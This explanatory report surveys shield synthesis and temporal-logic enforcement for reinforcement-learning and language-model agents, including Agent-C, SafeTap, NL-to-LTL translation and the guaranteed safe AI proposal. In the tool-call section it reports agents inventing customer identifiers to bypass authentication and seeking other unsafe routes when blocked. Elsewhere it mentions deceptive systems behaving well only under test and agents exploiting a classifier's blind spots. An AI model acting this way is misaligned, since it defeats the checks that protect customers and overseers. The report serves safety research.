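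A monitor pauses the agent when it detects a violation of the assumptions. A program then weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they aren't, the program weakens the guarantees too, using the environment's winning strategy to find the conflict. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The synthesis tool then builds a new shield, and the agent continues.

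Adding the goal that high water must always eventually clear exposed another hidden assumption. The goal was unrealizable because methane could last forever and keep the pump off. Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane occur again and again.

Agents trained under the original assumption were then tested in a mine that violated it. Across ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield always satisfied the repaired rules in testing, while agents with a fixed shield for both original rules never did. Average rewards were similar, at −765 and −747. A controller synthesized directly from the repaired specification was just as reliable but scored −1,018, so combining a shield with a learning agent was worthwhile. In a modified version of Seaquest, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The adaptive shield still kept the submarine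 from running out of oxygen but dropped the requirement to reach some divers.

These results measure compliance with weaker rules. The repaired pump specification permits flooding for as long as methane is present. That may be the right compromise, but the algorithm makes it without an engineer's input. The changes are readable, so someone can review them later. The repair also begins only after an assumption has failed, and conditions in a mine or on a motorway can keep changing while the software computes a new shield. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated repairs could become too slow for large specifications.

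### Partial observation and size

An agent often can't tell which state it is in. A shield can track the set of all states consistent with the agent's past actions and observations, and allow only actions that are safe in every one of them. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, so a model with 65 states, enough for an 8 × 8 grid, has more than 10¹⁹ of them.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and synthesize a smaller shield for each. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can block unsafe exits. The agent may take an action only if all the relevant shields allow it.

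In a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, computing several smaller shields instead of a single one reduced synthesis time from 598 seconds to 55. In a 20 × 20 grid, the smaller shields took 1,605 seconds in total, while the single shield was still unfinished after 100,000 seconds. Carr and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. But in the results that include state counts, the largest environments the new method could handle were about 1.6 to 5 times as large as the largest the old one could.

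Unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield had none. The smaller shields made learning somewhat harder, with 75% of training runs succeeding compared with 90% under a single shield, although both reached 95% after training. The method requires knowing every transition that could occur, but not the exact probabilities. Carr and colleagues chose the divisions by hand. Their safety theorem shows that no jointly allowed action leads to a trap, but it doesn't show that the separate shields always have an allowed action in common.

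The available tools have similar limits. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents a Python library for Tempest, which its developers believe is the only shield synthesis tool for probabilistic environments. Users previously had to write their own code to connect Tempest to a learning algorithm. Now they supply a model, a safety property and a risk limit, and add the shield to a standard training setup with a few lines of code. The library also generates the model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, so the model and the simulator match by construction.

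For any other environment, the user still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. An error in either can invalidate the guarantee. Tempest also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Its developers plan to replace this with a symbolic method that handles whole sets of states at once.

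## Can temporal logic govern language-model agents and open-ended behavior?

A shield needs a model of the environment but not of the agent, so in principle it can restrict a language model as easily as a small neural network. But its rules must refer to a fixed list of observations and actions. A robot's controls provide such a list, as do the software tools a language-model agent can call, but open-ended behavior such as giving advice does not.

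### A shield for a robot that takes orders in English

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) synthesized a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that follows commands in plain English. At each step, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates the command into a 17-bit action that encodes which feet touch the ground, the gait, one of 16 speeds, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope, wind and battery level. The shield is post-posed, so it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

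With this encoding, the safety rules are short formulas:

- G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G (slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- G (disturbance → F (gait = walk))

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each. Each scenario lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time. A human gave the commands in some runs, and a second copy of the language model planned them in others.

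| Source of commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 495 | 0 |
| Language model | 560 | 0 |
| Language model that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, robots committed about one violation per scenario. The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available at each step. Explaining its corrections to the planner reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59% in longer runs but did not eliminate them.

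Rodríguez and Sánchez take the zeros as confirmation that the shield enforces the specification, but the zeros don't show that the rules capture everything that makes a walking robot safe. A count of "instability events" would have been a more independent test, but Rodríguez and Sánchez report it only for unshielded robots. The third rule above can't contribute any violations, because no finite run can violate an "eventually" requirement. The simulator also changed the slope by at most two levels per step, which matches one of the assumptions that Rodríguez and Sánchez suggest for the environment but might not hold on a real hillside.

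The robots also received odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield reduced violations from 123 to 0, while the average speed fell 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08. Slowing down is often the right correction, but the experiments didn't measure whether the robots completed their tasks, so it is unknown how much the shield reduced their usefulness.

Rodríguez and Sánchez synthesized only the part of the robot's controller that enforces the rules, and left the planning to a human or a language model. Synthesis could in theory produce the whole controller, but they decided against this because no small finite model can faithfully capture terrain, foot contact and uncertain perception. A complete controller would be too cautious, rely on a drastically simplified model, or be too large to compute. Goals such as an efficient path are also hard to express as temporal rules.

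### Checking an agent's tool calls

Software agents act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up a customer's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call against temporal rules before the call runs. One rule for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer before looking up an order, and requires the order to belong to that customer.

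Plain LTL has a fixed set of true-or-false propositions, so it can't express that two calls concern the same order unless the engineer lists every possible order. Agent-C's rules can refer directly to order numbers and other values. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts in the shop's database and adds the call to the trace so far. A solver then checks whether the trace can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up to an earlier point in the text instead of starting again.

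Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, using 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer wanted something forbidden. Without Agent-C's restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of all tasks and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With them, both reached 100%. The unrestricted Claude agent carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 adversarial shop tasks, and the restricted one did so in none.

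The agents also became slightly more useful. Claude completed 80.5% of ordinary shop tasks correctly and within policy, up from 76.5%, and GPT-5 did so for 42.8% of airline tasks, up from 38.0%. However, the checks made ordinary tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B take 44% longer.

Agent-C looks ahead, but less strictly than a synthesized shield. It allows a call if some compliant continuation exists, while a shield allows an action only if the system can force compliance whatever the environment does. This is the difference between satisfiability and realizability that led Pnueli and Rosner to reformulate synthesis. Suppose a shop has two rules:

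- After opening a refund case, the agent must issue a refund.
- Before issuing a refund, the agent must have successfully identified the customer.

An agent could open a case for an unidentified customer, because the solver can assume that identification will succeed later. If identification fails, the agent can neither issue the refund nor finish properly. A shield would treat the result of the identification check as the environment's move and block the agent from opening the case until the check succeeded. Agent-C marks a run that ends with unmet obligations as an error, and its proof of compliance doesn't cover such runs.

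For many policies this weakness doesn't matter. If every rule only forbids a call or requires something to happen before it, an agent that has complied so far can always keep complying by making no more calls. There are no dead ends, so Agent-C's check permits the same calls as a synthesized shield would. Kamath and colleagues' example rules on identification and payment fraud are of this kind.

Other results with tool-using agents are less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. In one study, a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication and found other unsafe routes when the system blocked the first.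 The review attributes Agent-C's better results to the fact that Agent-C generates a permitted alternative instead of only blocking a call. It also gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

Developers can also score an agent's completed runs against temporal rules and train the agent to raise its score, but this training doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rules.

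### Detecting what the rules refer to

A formula's meaning depends on its basic propositions, and something has to determine at each step whether they are true. The shield checks "speed ≤ 3" by reading four bits, while Agent-C checks "this order belongs to this customer" by querying a database.

Ordinary language makes this harder even for robots. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. Many translation systems produce F (p₁ ∧ F p₂), which has the right structure but doesn't connect p₁ to the robot's search function or to the object that the robot's software calls "backpack". The paper's system makes these connections by choosing from a list of the robot's functions and objects. It produced formulas with the right meaning 95.5% of the time, about 1.4 times the rate of the best earlier system.

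There is no such list for "harm". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the reader and the world, so a robust formal version of the rule would need a very detailed model of both. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

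An engineer could train a classifier to detect harm and use its output as a proposition in the specification. The shield would then provably prevent everything the classifier flags, but not the harm it misses. If some of the missed actions earn a high reward, training will steer the agent toward them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. A classifier that seems accurate in ordinary conversations could therefore be much less accurate for an agent that has learned from the classifier's mistakes.

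### Requirements that no single run can violate

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. A system satisfies the formula if it is true of every trace the system can produce. Some important requirements can't be stated as a condition on each trace separately.

Probabilities are the simplest example. A single trace either contains a crash or doesn't, so it can't show that the chance of a crash is above one in a million. The shields that limit risk therefore needed probabilities in their models. Causal claims are another example. Whether an agent's advice caused an injury depends on what would have happened without it, and the trace records only what did happen.

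Other requirements compare several runs. Suppose an agent decides one loan application per run and must not treat men and women with the same finances differently. An agent that approves everyone meets this requirement, and so does one that refuses everyone. Any LTL formula for the requirement must therefore accept all the traces of both agents. An agent that approves men and refuses women violates the requirement, but each of its traces is also a trace of one of the first two agents, so the formula accepts it too. Therefore, no LTL formula can express the requirement.

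Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to be able to include all these kinds of properties. Richer logics, including probabilistic versions of temporal logic, can express them. But the synthesis method described earlier relies on an automaton that judges each trace separately, so it can't be reused unchanged for requirements that compare traces.

### Turning intentions into formulas

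Even when LTL can express a requirement, someone has to write the right formula. Small differences between English and logic make this difficult. Consider "when the alarm sounds, keep the valve closed until the operator resets it". A natural translation is

G (alarm → (closed U reset))

In LTL, however, "until" requires the reset to happen eventually. No controller can force an operator to press a button, so this specification is unrealizable, and the engineer would at least discover the mistake. The repaired rule lets the valve stay closed forever if no reset comes:

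G (alarm → ((closed U reset) ∨ G closed))

If a translator gets this part right but leaves out the first G, the mistake is harder to notice. The rule then applies only to an alarm at the first step. It is still realizable, so synthesis would produce a controller that provably satisfies the rule but can ignore every later alarm.

Language models could make formal specifications accessible to people who don't know logic, but they often get the specifications wrong. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cite success rates of 24.8% for GPT-4o and 34.2% for the best specially trained model. These figures come from a single benchmark for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, so they don't measure translation into LTL.

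More recent results for LTL are better but still far from reliable. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,900 English descriptions of formulas. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula with the right meaning for 67.7% of the descriptions and GPT-5.5 for 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Many of the formulas were randomly generated and more convoluted than an engineer would write. But on an older collection with simpler formulas, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 69.1% and GPT-5.5 only 73.8%.

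When the formulas had to refer to the colored regions that a simulated robot could visit, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48.4%. But the synthesis tool found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

Automatic checks catch few errors of meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the formulas produced by a specialized translation system were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Bayat and colleagues instead use fixed rules to translate each formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. This lets someone without training in logic notice a missing "always", but it can't help users who haven't considered the situation in which the rule will fail.

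Translation is easier when a policy already describes which tools an agent may call and when. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's written policy. The rules included some unnecessary checks, but a small agent performed just as well under them as under the handwritten rules, with 100% compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. The test covered only one policy, but the result suggests that a clear document and a short list of tools make translation much easier.

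### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that safety-critical AI should come with quantitative guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Tests alone can't provide them, partly because a deceptive system might behave well only while it recognizes that it is being tested. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

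- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

A shield is a small example of this approach. The abstraction is its world model, the temporal formula is its specification, and the synthesis algorithm supplies the proof. The proposal is much broader and also allows learned world models, several kinds of logic, and guarantees that are only probabilistic. It ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide, from handwritten rules for limited properties to a complete account of everything people might want in every context. The rules for the walking robot and the customer service agents are near the lower end.

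The proposal also addresses a weakness of the shields described earlier, which may allow every action once the environment departs from the abstraction. In its self-driving car example, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions fail, a backup system that relies on weaker ones takes over and maintains a smaller set of core safety rules.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of the three replies Dalrymple and colleagues give is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model still yields a guarantee, though a weaker one. This is sound, but over many steps the guarantee may become too weak to be useful, as the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ showed.

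Second, they argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But a planner needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do and every relevant response from its surroundings. An AI system's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can inspect and trust.

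Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models where they are available, but it doesn't show that such models can support high confidence in open-ended settings.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a range of possible human behavior instead of predicting what each person will do, much as synthesis allows the environment any move that fits the abstraction. This avoids false precision, but it can make useful behavior impossible to guarantee. For example, if the model allows readers to misuse any piece of medical information, a chatbot can guarantee that it never contributes to harm only by withholding all medical information.

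They expect AI progress to make specifications easier to write. AI systems could propose rules, criticize them, and find situations where two candidate rules conflict. This would help people discover omissions, but someone would still have to decide which rule was right. Better automated theorem proving helps mainly with the verifier and can't correct a specification that omits something important.

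Dalrymple and colleagues point out that designers can sometimes specify a whole system without specifying each part. For example, a rule that a car must not collide with anything can be precise even though nobody has a complete formal definition of correct object recognition. They also recommend starting with simpler targets, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesizer can compare each requested sequence with a fixed list. Banning every sequence that could help someone make a pathogen would be far more ambitious, because that would require a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.
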